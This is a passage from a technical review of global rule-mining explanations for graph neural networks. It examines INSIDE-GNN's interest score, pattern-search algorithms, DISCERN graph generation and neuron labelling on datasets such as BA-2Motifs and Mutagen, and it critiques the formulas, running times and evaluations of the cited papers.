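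The printed probabilities give 3.13 only if the logarithms are base 2, which the paper does not mention. The base does not affect the ranking, but it does affect any fixed cut-off. INSIDE-GNN stops when the score drops below 10, which with natural logarithms would be equivalent to a cut-off of 14.4 bits per unit of description length.

### What a score of 10 means

The score is a sum over graphs, so it grows with the dataset. A pattern of two components that is worth 3 bits per graph passes the cut-off if it occurs in eight graphs of one class and none of the other, since 24/2.2 = 10.9. Eight graphs are 1.6% of a class on BA-2Motifs and 0.3% of the larger class on Mutagen. The weights also make the requirement differ between classes. On the AIDS data, the same pattern would need eight graphs of the larger class but only two of the smaller.

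The number of rules found on each dataset fits this. INSIDE-GNN can return at most 60 rules, ten for each combination of three layers and two classes. It returned 60 on each of the three largest datasets (Mutagen, AIDS and BBBP), where this limit ended the search and the cut-off had no effect. On the three smallest, it found 20 rules for BA-2Motifs, 47 for DD and 29 for Proteins. The datasets differ in other ways, so size may not fully explain the difference.

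A pattern can also score above 10 by chance. Suppose every Mutagen molecule has 30 atoms and five components are each on at random at half of the atoms, regardless of the predicted class. The pattern of all five would occur in about 61% of the molecules in each class. The counts would still differ slightly by chance, and each extra molecule adds 5 bits to the sum. The score would average zero with a standard deviation of about 45, so roughly 40% of such patterns would pass the cut-off for a given class. The search also picks the best of a million candidates, which makes high scores by chance even more likely.

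Real activations are not random, and the best rules score far above what chance could produce. The BA-2Motifs pattern found in 474 houses and 16 rings has a difference of 458 graphs, while the corresponding chance variation would be at most about 16. Scores not far above 10, however, may be due to chance. Dividing the score by the number of graphs would make it comparable between datasets but would not identify which scores are due to chance. Shuffling the predicted classes among the molecules and repeating the search would identify them, but each shuffle would require a new search.

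Scores from different layers are also hard to compare because the score increases when activations become rarer, since each one is then worth more bits. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found that scores increase from the first layer to the third and conclude that the later features are more discriminating, but rarer activations could also explain the increase. Counting the graphs in which each rule is present gives better evidence for their conclusion. On BA-2Motifs, AIDS, DD and Proteins, the rules whose presence best separates the classes belong to the last layer.

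### Cells that are not independent

The formula for information content adds up bits across components and graphs, which is valid only if the cells of the matrix are independent. This independence follows from maximizing the entropy when the row and column totals are the only constraints, and De Bie stresses that he did not impose it. The model is therefore a fair summary of what someone who knows only the totals would believe, but not a realistic description of a neural network.

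For example, two components of a layer may have learned almost the same weights, so that both are always on at the same half of the nodes. Under the background model, both would be on at only about a quarter of the nodes. The pair is therefore worth about 2 bits per graph, although the second component adds nothing to the first. In the same graphs, the pair scores 0.91 per graph and one component alone scores 0.63, so redundancy inside the network can be mistaken for a discovery.

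Nodes are not independent either, because their ego-graphs overlap. Counting only one node per graph prevents a single nitro group from adding to the total several times, but it does not correct for repetition between molecules. The network is deterministic, so two atoms of the same element in identical surroundings have identical rows. If an arrangement of atoms occurs in 300 molecules of one class, the bits for the pattern it activates are added 300 times. Most of that sum could reflect only how the network represents this arrangement and how many molecules contain it.

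A richer background model could remove some of the predictable patterns. De Bie's method accepts any property of the data whose expected value the user can state, so the model could use separate column totals for each chemical element. If a component is on at every oxygen and nowhere else, and a tenth of the atoms are oxygens, each activation carries about 3.3 bits of information under the present model. With separate totals for oxygen it would carry none, which is reasonable because the network received the element as input. De Bie expects that if users leave some of their beliefs out of the model, the first patterns will be uninteresting until they have covered what is missing. INSIDE-GNN returns at most ten rules per layer and class, so each uninteresting rule would take up one of only a few places.

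### The price of a component

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose the value of 0.6 in the description length to express a slight preference for shorter patterns. De Bie's framework lets the user set this value, so the ranking depends on the user's preference. In the worked example, {a, b} scores 2.73 before the update and {d} scores 2.5. If each component added more than 1 to the description length instead of 0.6, {d} would rank higher.

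The fixed term of 1 in the description length also affects the ranking, because the score is a ratio. Without this term, {a, b} would score 6/1.2 = 5 and {d} would score 4/0.6 = 6.67, reversing their order. The papers state that the term has no influence on the ranking, which would be true if the description length were subtracted.

With these settings, the score tends to favour long patterns. If every component is worth 1 bit and the support stays the same, a pattern of one component scores 0.63 per graph, one of five scores 1.25 and one of ten scores 1.43, because the fixed penalty is spread over more components. The score favours short patterns only in comparison with the raw information content, which would grow tenfold from one component to ten. The best ring pattern on BA-2Motifs, for example, has ten components, half of those in the layer.

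The formula also leaves out the length of describing where a pattern holds. In De Bie's version for tables, a pattern consists of a set of rows and a set of columns, and the description length includes both, because the user needs both to know which cells are 1. INSIDE-GNN counts only the components, even though a rule's score can include bits from one node in each of perhaps hundreds of graphs. Its ratio therefore rewards wide support more than De Bie's does.

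## Searching for the best patterns

A layer of 20 components has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns, including the empty one, and INSIDE-GNN has to search them separately for each class. It also has to search again after choosing each rule, because that choice changes the scores of the remaining patterns. Finding 60 rules, the maximum for a network, can therefore take 60 searches.

### Branch and bound

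Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use an exhaustive method called branch and bound. The search keeps a set $A$ of chosen components and a set of components still available. It takes the first available component and explores all the patterns that add it to $A$, then all those that leave it out. When no components are available, $A$ is a complete pattern, and the search compares its score with the best so far. This would visit every pattern once, but two tests allow the search to abandon a branch early.

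The first test is whether a pattern is closed, meaning that adding any other component would remove at least one graph from its support. The search adds components to each pattern until it is closed. If this requires a component that the search has already excluded, the closed pattern belongs to another branch, so the search abandons the current branch. In the example with four small graphs, only five of the 63 non-empty patterns are closed for class 1: {1, 6}, {1, 2, 6}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 5, 6}.

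This shortcut can miss good patterns. Both class 1 graphs that contain {3, 5} also contain {3, 4, 5}, so the search skips the shorter pattern. But {3, 5} scores 0.7 and {3, 4, 5} only 0.6, because component 4 adds little information and makes the description longer. The search finds the best pattern in the example, {1, 6}, because it is closed. On real data, the search could skip the best pattern, especially if some component is on almost everywhere. Adding that component to a pattern adds 0.6 to the description length but almost no information.

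The second test calculates an upper bound, a number that no pattern in the branch can exceed. If the bound is below the best score so far, the search abandons the branch. Let $U$ be the union of $A$ and the available components, and let $b(v,k) = -\log_2 P(H[v,k]=1)$ be the surprise of component $k$ at node $v$. Every pattern in the branch contains $A$ and lies within $U$. The bound makes the most favourable assumption about each part of the score:

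- For the rule's own class, every graph that contains $A$ stays in the support and contributes the bits of all the components in $U$, while the description is as short as it can be, with only $|A|$ components.
- For the other class, only the graphs that contain all of $U$ at one node count, since no pattern in the branch can avoid them. They contribute only the bits of $A$, and the description is as long as it can be.

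$$UB(A) = \omega_c\,\frac{\sum_{G_i \text{ in } c,\ \text{contains } A}\ \max_v \sum_{k\in U} b(v,k)}{0.6\,|A|+1} \;-\; \omega_{1-c}\,\frac{\sum_{G_i \text{ in } 1-c,\ \text{contains } U}\ \max_v \sum_{k\in A} b(v,k)}{0.6\,|U|+1}$$

(The papers write $U$ as "A & A.Pot" and define "&" as the bitwise "and". That would give the empty set, since a component cannot be both chosen and still available, so they must mean the union.)

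Suppose the search has found {1, 6}, with a score of 1.9, and is now at $A$ = {1, 2} with components 3 to 6 available. The bound is about 3.0, so the search continues, although the best pattern in this branch scores only 1.25. After the search leaves out components 3, 4 and 5, the bound falls to 1.6, which is below 1.9, so the search stops exploring this branch. The bound is even looser near the top of the tree, where it includes the bits of nearly all 20 components for every graph and divides by a very short description length. Most pruning therefore has to happen deeper in the tree, and it works better if the search finds a high-scoring pattern early.

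The bound can also subtract too much, because Kamal and colleagues take the second maximum over all nodes that activate $A$. Suppose the pattern {a, b} is worth 2 bits in each of three graphs of the rule's class and two graphs of the other class, so that it scores (6 − 4)/2.2 = 0.9. If the two graphs of the other class each also have a node where only $a$ is on, worth 5 bits, the bound at {a} is 6/1.6 − 10/2.2 = −0.8, and the search could discard the branch that contains {a, b}. Taking the maximum only over nodes that activate all of $U$ would fix this.

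Anyone reimplementing the algorithm should also reset the best score to zero before searching for each new rule. The printed pseudocode keeps the previous rule's best score, so it would reject every later rule with a lower score.

### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Kamal and colleagues tested two faster methods that examine only some of the patterns. Beam search starts with single components and keeps the 20 with the highest scores. It then extends each of these by one component in every possible way, keeps the best 20 again, and repeats this until the patterns have nine components. It returns the highest-scoring pattern from any stage. If patterns can only require components to be on, it scores at most 2,500 candidates per rule, about 0.2% of all patterns.

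With a beam of 20, the search keeps every component of a 20-component layer, so it tries all 190 pairs. It then keeps only 20 of those pairs, and from this stage on it can miss good patterns. If three components separate the classes well together but no two of them do, the search may drop all three of their pairs and never try the three together. The limit of nine components also excludes some good patterns, such as INSIDE-GNN's best ring pattern on BA-2Motifs, which has ten.

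Monte Carlo tree search uses random trials to decide where to look. Each point in its tree is a partial rule, in which some components have a fixed status and the others are still undecided. One iteration has four steps:

1. Starting from the empty rule, the search moves down the tree. At each step it prefers branches with high scores so far, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, and it avoids branches whose upper bound is below the best score.
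2. It completes the partial rule by giving each undecided component a random status.
3. It scores the completed rule and adds the result to the record of every point on the path.
4. It adds the possible next choices to the tree.

Kamal and colleagues ran up to 100,000 iterations for each rule, stopping earlier if the search had visited any point more than 500 times. They set the constant that controls the bonus to 100. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, who used the same kind of search to generate graphs, explain that too large a constant makes the search almost random, while too small a constant can trap it near the first good result. The right value depends on the size of the scores, which range from 700 for the best rule in one search down to the cut-off of 10. A constant that suits the first rule may therefore make the search for later rules close to random.

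Because the trials are random, two runs can also return different rules. *Odin* (2026) gives this as a reason for using beam search. Its system searches knowledge graphs (networks of facts) for healthcare and insurance companies whose reviewers must be able to reproduce the evidence. Fixing the random seed would make a run repeatable, but the rules would still depend on the seed. Kamal and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs.

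### Running times

The table gives the time, in hours and minutes, to mine all the rules of a network. The first column comes from Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, who report seconds (for example, 5,160 for AIDS and 212,400 for DD). The other three columns come from Kamal and colleagues.

| Dataset | Exhaustive, INSIDE-GNN paper | Exhaustive, Kamal and colleagues | Monte Carlo | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
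| BA-2Motifs | 0:03 | 2:22 | 0:37 | under 0:20 |
| AIDS | 1:26 | 11:14 | 14:24 | under 0:20 |
| BBBP | 1:40 | 13:29 | 5:15 | under 0:20 |
| Mutagen | 11:39 | 69:16 | 35:10 | under 0:20 |
| Proteins | 2:17 | – | – | – |
| DD | 59:00 | – | – | – |

Kamal and colleagues found that Monte Carlo search takes about half as long as exhaustive search on Mutagen but longer on AIDS. They attribute the longer time on AIDS to the last layer and say that the search ended early because it exceeded its time limit.

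The INSIDE-GNN paper reports much shorter times for exhaustive search on the same datasets, by a factor of about six on Mutagen and 47 on BA-2Motifs. Both papers used Python, the same processor model and networks of the same size, and neither explains the difference. It may come from the code or from the particular networks used. The exhaustive search in the INSIDE-GNN paper was faster than Monte Carlo search on all four datasets, so the evidence that Monte Carlo search saves time is weak. Beam search is still much faster on the three molecular datasets.

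The running time of the INSIDE-GNN search depends only partly on the number of nodes, so a user cannot predict it for a new dataset from size alone. The search took about 86 seconds per rule on AIDS, which has about 31,000 nodes, but about 9 seconds on BA-2Motifs, which has about 25,000, probably because the two tests cut off more branches on BA-2Motifs.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that the search has to run only once per network. They still conclude from these times that the method is feasible but not yet practical, and they suggest beam search and Monte Carlo search as replacements.

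### Why finding the best rule can lower the total

Kamal and colleagues compared the searches by adding up the scores of the rules each one found. Exhaustive search had the highest total on the three molecular datasets, followed by Monte Carlo search and then beam search. On BA-2Motifs, however, Monte Carlo search had a higher total than exhaustive search. For class 0 in the last layer, the first two rules scored 700 and 261 (961 in total) with exhaustive search, and 674 and 433 (1,107 in total) with Monte Carlo search.

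This can happen even if the exhaustive search is exact, because it looks for the best next rule rather than the best set of rules. Suppose every activation is worth 2 bits and the components $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are never active in the other class. In 100 graphs, a node activates all four. In 20 more graphs, a node activates only $a$ and $b$, and in another 20, only $c$ and $d$.

| Order of choice | First rule | Second rule | Total |
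|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule first | {a, b, c, d}: 800/3.4 = 235 | {a, b}: 80/2.2 = 36 | 271 |
| Two shorter rules | {a, b}: 480/2.2 = 218 | {c, d}: 480/2.2 = 218 | 436 |

The longest pattern has the highest score, but choosing it first makes everything in the 100 graphs expected, so the next rule can gain points only from the 20 remaining graphs. If the search starts with {a, b} instead, the first rule scores 17 points lower, but {c, d} keeps its full score.

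Monte Carlo search does not plan ahead either. On BA-2Motifs it missed the best first rule and happened to choose one that let the second rule score higher. It would be more reliable to keep several candidates for the first rule, find the best second rule for each, and compare the total scores. This would multiply the already long running time of exhaustive search, but it might be practical with beam search.

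### Searching by frequency

Raj and Mileo avoid the repeated searches by mining frequent patterns first and considering the classes afterwards. They use FP-growth, a standard algorithm for finding sets of items that often occur together. The algorithm counts how often each component is on and drops those below the minimum support. It then sorts the remaining components of each row from most to least common and stores the rows in a tree, where rows that begin with the same components share a path. Each point on a path records how many rows pass through it. To find the frequent patterns that contain a given component, the algorithm collects the paths leading to that component, builds a smaller tree from them and repeats the process.

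FP-growth can stop extending a pattern as soon as it becomes too rare, because adding a component never increases the number of nodes that activate it. INSIDE-GNN's interest score can rise or fall when a component is added, so branch and bound needs a separate upper bound.

Raj and Mileo keep only the closed frequent patterns. They count nodes rather than graphs, so a pattern is closed if adding any component would make it hold at fewer nodes. Skipping the other patterns loses nothing here, because each one holds at exactly the same nodes as a longer pattern and so has the same support, confidence and lift. They then rank the closed patterns by confidence and keep up to 100 per layer.

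In exchange, the method misses rare patterns that are specific to one class. It can also return nearly identical patterns, because it removes a pattern only if a longer one holds at exactly the same nodes.

Frequency does not always keep the number of patterns manageable either. If each component is on at a random half of the nodes, about 60,000 patterns would pass a minimum support of 1% in a layer of 20 components, and about 83 million would in a layer of 64. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point to a similar problem in earlier work by Tran and d'Avila Garcez, who mined rules from deep belief networks, an older type of neural network. FP-growth is better suited to layers where each node activates only a few components. Raj and Mileo say in their abstract that they report computing requirements and scaling, but the paper contains no running times.

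### Choosing a search for a given layer width

INSIDE-GNN, Kamal and colleagues' comparison and ActiMine-GNN all use layers of 20 components, so their results do not show how the searches perform on wider layers. The number of candidates gives a rough idea:

| Components in the layer | Possible patterns | Most candidates in a beam search (width 20, depth 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 2,500 |
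| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4,432 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9,584 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 19,888 |

Exhaustive search is reasonable for up to about 20 components if the dataset is no larger than AIDS or BBBP and a run of a few hours is acceptable. Running beam search first and using its best score as the starting threshold lets the upper bound cut off branches from the beginning.

Each additional component doubles the number of patterns. If the running time grew at the same rate, the 11 hours and 39 minutes for Mutagen would become more than 15 days at 25 components. Pruning might reduce this time, but a trial run is needed to confirm that. Beam search is the sensible default for about 25 or more components. Training a narrower network just to make exhaustive search possible would not help, because the patterns would explain that network instead of the original.

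A beam of 20 keeps every component in a layer of 20 but fewer than a third of them in a layer of 64, so the beam should grow with the layer. A quick test is to double the beam and check whether the rules change. A stricter test is to pick 20 components of the wider layer at random, run both beam search and exhaustive search on only those components, and compare the scores. This shows how much beam search misses on that network, but it cannot reveal patterns that include components outside the sample.

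## Describing a pattern as a piece of graph

The best "house" pattern that INSIDE-GNN found on BA-2Motifs consists of components 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 of the third layer. A chemist can't interpret a list like this without knowing what the nodes that activate the pattern have in common, in terms of atoms, bonds and rings. The INSIDE-GNN researchers have tried describing these nodes by numerical properties, mining the fragments around them, generating an artificial graph that matches the pattern, and picking a typical real graph.

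### Numerical conditions on nodes

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compute each node's degree (the number of its neighbours), the number of triangles it belongs to, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge) and its betweenness (the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it). They also compute sums and means of these numbers over the node's neighbourhood. They then use a standard program to search for conditions, such as "degree 2 and no triangles", that separate the nodes that activate the pattern from those that do not.

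The program ranks descriptions by weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc). If $N$ is the number of nodes in the comparison, $n_D$ the number that fit the description, $n_+$ the number that activate the pattern and $n_{D+}$ the number that do both, then

$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = \frac{n_D}{N}\left(\frac{n_{D+}}{n_D} - \frac{n_+}{N}\right).$$

Suppose 80 of 200 nodes activate a pattern, and a description fits 70 nodes, of which 60 activate it. The pattern holds at 86% of the nodes that fit and at 40% of all nodes, so the score is 0.35 × (0.857 − 0.4) = 0.16. A perfect description of the same pattern would score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The maximum of 0.25 is possible only if exactly half of the nodes activate the pattern, and the minimum is −0.25, for a description that fits exactly the wrong half. (The paper gives −1 as the minimum, which the formula cannot reach.)

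The house pattern occurs in 474 house graphs and 16 ring graphs. Its description, which scores 0.24, is a node of degree 2 that belongs to no triangle but has a neighbour that does. This node is a floor corner of the house. Its neighbours are the other floor corner and a corner under the roof that belongs to the triangle.

The score of 0.24 is less impressive than it looks. WRAcc cannot exceed the share of nodes that fit the description. Each house has two floor corners, so they make up at most 4% of the 25,000 nodes, and the score over all nodes could be at most 0.04. A score of 0.24 also requires that between 40% and 60% of the nodes in the comparison activate the pattern. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues must therefore have compared the nodes that activate the pattern with a similar number of other nodes, though they do not say so. A description can score well in such a comparison and still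 have many exceptions. For example, if 1,000 of 25,000 nodes activate a pattern, and a description fits all of them and 4% of the others, it scores 0.24 on a balanced sample. But 4% of the others is 960 nodes, so almost half of the nodes that fit the description do not activate the pattern.

For a ring pattern, the program described a node with no triangles around it, whose degree and neighbours' degrees add up to 7. This fits a ring node beside the one that connects the ring to the rest of the graph (2 + 2 + 3). A floor corner of a house usually has the same sum, so only the triangle distinguishes the two descriptions. This is consistent with a network that classifies the graphs by whether they contain a triangle and does not use the five-node ring. It does not prove this, because none of the properties counts rings of more than three nodes, so the program could not have described a larger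 ring directly.

Some descriptions also use information that the network does not have. The description of one ring rule includes a betweenness of 0.0761, which means that the node is on shortest paths between 21 of the 276 pairs of other nodes in a 25-node graph. A ring node beside the connecting node has exactly this value, because it is on the shortest paths from its other neighbour to the connecting node and to the 20 nodes outside the ring. The description finds the right nodes, but betweenness depends on the whole graph, while a third-layer embedding depends only on what is within three edges of the node. The network must therefore be responding to something else that these nodes share.

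### Fragments mined from molecules

For molecules, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues look for fragments typical of the atoms that activate a pattern. They take the ego-graph of each such atom, with a radius equal to the layer number, so that no fragment extends beyond the part of the molecule that can affect the atom's embedding. They compare these ego-graphs with the molecules in which no atom activates the pattern, and report the fragment with the highest WRAcc.

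This comparison is uneven because a whole molecule contains many more fragments than an ego-graph. A common fragment will occur in most of the molecules and score poorly even if the pattern responds to it. In their papers on DISCERN, a later method, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe a fairer comparison, which uses the ego-graphs of other nodes.

The search uses gSpan, an algorithm that grows fragments one edge at a time and drops those that become too rare. Like INSIDE-GNN's interest score, WRAcc can rise when a fragment grows, so pruning needs an upper bound. Multiplying out the formula gives $n_{D+}/N - (n_D/N)(n_+/N)$. If every fragment must occur in at least $s$ examples ($s$ is 10 in the experiments), then

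$$\mathrm{WRAcc} \le \frac{n_{D+}}{N} - \frac{s}{N}\cdot\frac{n_+}{N}.$$

The right-hand side can only fall as the fragment grows, because a larger fragment occurs in fewer ego-graphs.

On Mutagen, several of the fragments that scored above 0.1 match toxicophores, structures that chemists associate with toxicity. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues identify a nitrogen with two oxygens as an aromatic nitro group, a nitrogen with two hydrogens as part of an aromatic amine, and a group of six carbons as a fragment of a bay region or K-region (regions found in molecules made of several fused carbon rings). They also state that the negative class is the mutagenic one.

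These names are more specific than the fragments. "Aromatic" means the group is attached to a ring such as benzene, but neither nitrogen fragment includes a ring. A nitrogen with two hydrogens occurs in any primary amine, aromatic or not. The fragments therefore do not show whether the network distinguishes aromatic amines from other amines.

The match with known toxicophores is also weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because Kazius, McGuire and Bursi derived the list of toxicophores in 2005 from the same 4,337 compounds. Any method that finds fragments associated with mutagenicity in this dataset should rediscover parts of the list, even one that doesn't use a neural network. Mining fragments directly from the compounds' true classes would show how much of the result comes from the data alone.

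### The comparison with XGNN

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared their fragments with the output of XGNN, which generates graphs that the network assigns to a given class with high probability. They used XGNN to generate 20 graphs of at most six atoms for each of the two classes of Mutagen. Only one of the 40 graphs occurs in any molecule of the dataset. For the other 39, the largest part shared with a real molecule averaged about 60% of the graph. Some could not be drawn flat without crossing edges, which is unusual in chemistry.

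The only realistic graph was a carbon bonded to two carbons and a hydrogen. It occurs in 21,100 ego-graphs, so it is unlikely to make a compound mutagenic. INSIDE-GNN also found this fragment for some rules, with a WRAcc below 0.1.

Fragments mined from real molecules are certain to pass a test of whether they occur in real molecules, so this result is weak evidence about which method explains the network better. An unrealistic graph with a high class probability still reveals something about the network, even if only a flaw. The six-atom limit was also a handicap, since a benzene ring with a nitro group has nine atoms, not counting hydrogens.

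### Graphs generated to match a pattern

A mined fragment is typical of the atoms that activate a pattern, but nobody has checked that the fragment itself activates the pattern. DISCERN, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches by building small graphs around a central node and running the network on them. It looks for the graph whose central node has the embedding closest to the pattern.

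It first cuts off embedding values above 1, so that extreme values do not dominate. If $a_k$ is 1 for components in the pattern and 0 for the others, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the value of component $k$ after the cut-off, the two measures of closeness are

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\sum_k a_k\varepsilon_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \varepsilon_k^2}}, \qquad \text{cross-entropy score} = \sum_k a_k \log \varepsilon_k.$$

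Both are higher for a closer match. The pattern {1, 6} in the example with four small graphs shows how they differ:

| Node | Non-zero components | Activates {1, 6} | Cosine | Cross-entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$, node 3 | 1: 0.2, 2: 0.1, 6: 0.2 | yes | 0.94 | −3.22 |
| $G_2$, node 2 | 1: 0.1, 3: 0.1, 5: 0.1, 6: 0.4 | yes | 0.81 | −3.22 |
| $G_1$, node 1 | 1: 0.1, 2: 0.2, 6: 0.3 | yes | 0.76 | −3.51 |
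| $G_1$, node 4 | 2: 0.1, 6: 0.2 | no | 0.63 | −∞ |

Cosine is lower when components outside the pattern are on or when those inside it are unequal. The cross-entropy score ignores everything outside the pattern, and a single missing component makes it minus infinity. But if five components of a six-component pattern are equal and the sixth is zero, the cosine is still 0.91, although the node does not activate the pattern. In the longer paper on DISCERN, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues add a relative version, which subtracts the graph's highest cross-entropy score for any other rule. This favours graphs that match only one rule.

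DISCERN also scores how realistic the graph is. It averages the log-probability of each edge, given the two elements it connects, and adds the average log-probability of each atom's degree, given its element. Atoms with too few neighbours get a smaller penalty, because the graph is meant to be part of a larger molecule. The final score is $\beta$ times the closeness plus $(1-\beta)$ times the realism, with $\beta = 0.5$. Raising $\beta$ should therefore make the graphs less realistic, but the paper reports the opposite. The formula or the plot probably has the two weights reversed, which makes no difference at $\beta = 0.5$.

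DISCERN uses a Monte Carlo tree search like the one Kamal and colleagues used to find patterns, but each step adds an edge to a small graph. For each rule, 5,000 iterations take 20 to 50 seconds. The graphs can have at most six nodes, so DISCERN could not produce a benzene ring with a nitro group even if a pattern responded to exactly that structure.

The shorter paper compares the methods by the average distance between the best graph's embedding and the rule written as a vector of ones and zeros. A lower value is better. For XGNN++, the researchers adapted XGNN to optimize the same scores with the same number of calls to the network.

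| Method | AIDS | BBBP | Mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 4.60 | 4.37 | 4.13 |
| Mined fragments (gSpan) | 3.69 | 3.82 | 4.17 |
| XGNN++, cosine | 4.13 | 4.42 | 4.57 |
| DISCERN, cosine | 3.12 | 3.08 | 3.39 |
| DISCERN, cross-entropy | 3.29 | 3.32 | 3.68 |

The longer paper gives somewhat different figures (3.47 for DISCERN with cosine and 3.90 for mined fragments on Mutagen), but the same method is ahead. DISCERN's lead over mined fragments is unsurprising, since of the two only DISCERN is designed to match the embedding. Its lead over XGNN++ is better evidence that the tree search works.

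None of these distances shows whether a graph activates its rule. If a rule has four components, a node where all four have the value 3 and everything else is zero activates the rule at a distance of 4, while a node where everything is zero doesn't activate it but is only 2 away. Values above 1 do affect the results in the table, because a node with no activated components can be at most √20 ≈ 4.47 away, and XGNN++ averages 4.57 on Mutagen. Neither paper reports the share of rules that the generated graphs activate, which would be more useful.

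The graphs are not always chemically possible. For one rule closely associated with mutagenicity, the cross-entropy version produced a hydrogen with two bonds. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that replacing it with two separate hydrogens gives a similar embedding and a realistic structure, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees realistic graphs. They also warn that DISCERN may add irrelevant structure. For example, if a pattern responds only to the presence of oxygen, DISCERN still has to produce a complete graph, and a chemist could mistake the rest of it for part of the feature. They suggest a "wild-card" label for atoms whose element is irrelevant.

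### A median of real graphs

Kamal and colleagues avoid impossible molecules by choosing a real graph. From all the graphs that support a rule, they take the median, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. The median activates the rule because every graph in the set does. In the AIDS dataset, some rules have more than 10,000 supporting graphs but there are only 2,000 molecules, so these graphs are presumably ego-graphs.

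They measure distance with optimal transport, which treats each graph as a quantity of mass spread evenly over its nodes and finds the cheapest way to move one graph's mass onto the other's. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass moved from node $i$ to node $j$, the cost is

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j} d(a_i,b_j)\,\pi_{ij} \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i,j,k,l} |C_1(i,k) - C_2(j,l)|\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}.$$

The first part of the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares the elements of the matched atoms. The second compares $C_1(i,k)$, the number of edges between atoms $i$ and $k$ in one graph, with $C_2(j,l)$, the number between their counterparts $j$ and $l$ in the other.

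Kamal and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which gives most of the weight to structure. Replacing one atom in a chain of three carbons with nitrogen then gives a distance of 0.07, and joining the ends of the chain into a ring gives a distance of 0.20. The choice is questionable for mutagenicity, where a single nitrogen can matter a great deal. They argue that structure and elements are correlated in molecules anyway.

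Calculating every pairwise distance is slow, so Kamal and colleagues also use an approximation. They pick graphs one at a time, favoring those far from the ones already picked, and stop when the next graph is practically identical to one already picked. They then find the median of the selection. For one Mutagen rule with 3,490 supporting graphs, this process stopped after 1,239 graphs and saved almost 60% of the time. But the approximate median was 0.8 from the true one, a distance they consider large for this set, and it lacked the true median's nitrogen.

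They suggest that the approximation may represent the set better because it leaves out duplicates. This is doubtful when the aim is to explain a rule. If the same arrangement of atoms activates the rule in hundreds of molecules, that is a good reason to count it hundreds of times.

A median can contain atoms unrelated to the rule. Kamal and colleagues therefore repeatedly remove the atom whose removal raises the cosine most, stopping when no removal raises it further. For one AIDS rule, this raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms. The trimmed graph still comes from a real molecule, but a higher cosine does not guarantee that it activates the rule, so trimming can lose the median's main advantage.

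DISCERN and the median both give one graph per rule, so they are open to the objection that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues raised against XGNN, which gives one graph per class. If both nitro groups and amines activate a pattern, its median will show one of them or a compromise between the two.

### How descriptions can mislead

Different rules often get the same description. Of the six third-layer house rules that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe on BA-2Motifs, four have practically the same conditions, a degree of 2 and one triangle next to the node. Some fragments also appear several times on Mutagen. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that the network may contain redundant parts, that the descriptions may be too crude to show how the rules differ, or that the rules may respond to different atoms of the same fragment. For example, a carbon–nitrogen bond looks the same whether the carbon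 or the nitrogen activates the pattern. Comparing the sets of supporting atoms would help decide between these explanations. Two rules that hold at the same atoms are redundant, but if one holds at carbons and the other at nitrogens, marking the activated atom in the fragment would be enough to tell them apart.

A description can also fit the data without describing what activates the pattern. If nitro groups in a dataset were nearly always attached to benzene rings, a pattern that responds only to the ring could get a description that mentions only the nitro group. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that their mined descriptions need to be checked against the network. One test would be to replace the nitro group in real molecules with something else and see whether the pattern is still active at the same atoms. This would be better than running the network on the isolated fragment,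 which is too strict a test because cutting the fragment out changes the degrees of its outer atoms and therefore the embeddings.

Such a check is needed even when the answer is a familiar toxic structure, because so many structures are toxic in some way that a chemist can find support for almost any answer. For a second rule associated with mutagenicity, gSpan and the cross-entropy version of DISCERN found part of an amine group, the cosine version found a vinylidene group (a carbon with a double bond to a CH₂), and the relative version found ammonia. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that all of these are known to be toxic, but they cannot all accurately describe the same rule unless it responds to several things. The vinylidene group, unlike the others, contains no nitrogen. DISCERN also doesn't choose bond types, so the atoms of its "vinylidene" group could equally be part of an ordinary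 carbon chain. A chemist could guard against finding support too easily by asking colleagues to judge the graphs without knowing which ones came from rules for the mutagenic class.

### Naming single neurons

Describing patterns would be unnecessary if each component had a clear meaning of its own. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) looked for such meanings by giving each neuron (component) a logical label. They started from simple concepts such as "is an oxygen" or "is next to a nitrogen", combined them with "and", "or" and "not", and used beam search to find the combination that best matched the nodes where the neuron was active.

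The score multiplies two numbers. The first is the overlap, which is the number of nodes where the label fits and the neuron's activation is above a threshold, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on the nodes where both are true. If a neuron is above its threshold at 10 nodes, the label fits 12, and 8 are in both groups, the overlap is 8/14 = 0.57. If these 8 nodes have 90% of the activation, the score is 0.51.

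On MUTAG, the researchers found neurons that respond to NO₂ groups, others that respond to carbon rings, and one that responds to atoms that are neither fluorine nor chlorine and have exactly one carbon neighbour. INSIDE-GNN cannot express this last concept as a single fragment, because a fragment cannot exclude an element. However, the labels can contain only concepts that the researchers supplied.

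Single neurons also shared descriptions. At least three neurons in the MUTAG network responded to NO₂. In a network that classifies films as action or romance from graphs of their actors, one neuron responded to nodes with at most seven neighbours and another to nodes with at most five. Their descriptions are nearly the same, but the first neuron strongly indicated action and the second romance. A description of what activates a neuron is therefore not enough to predict its effect on the output.

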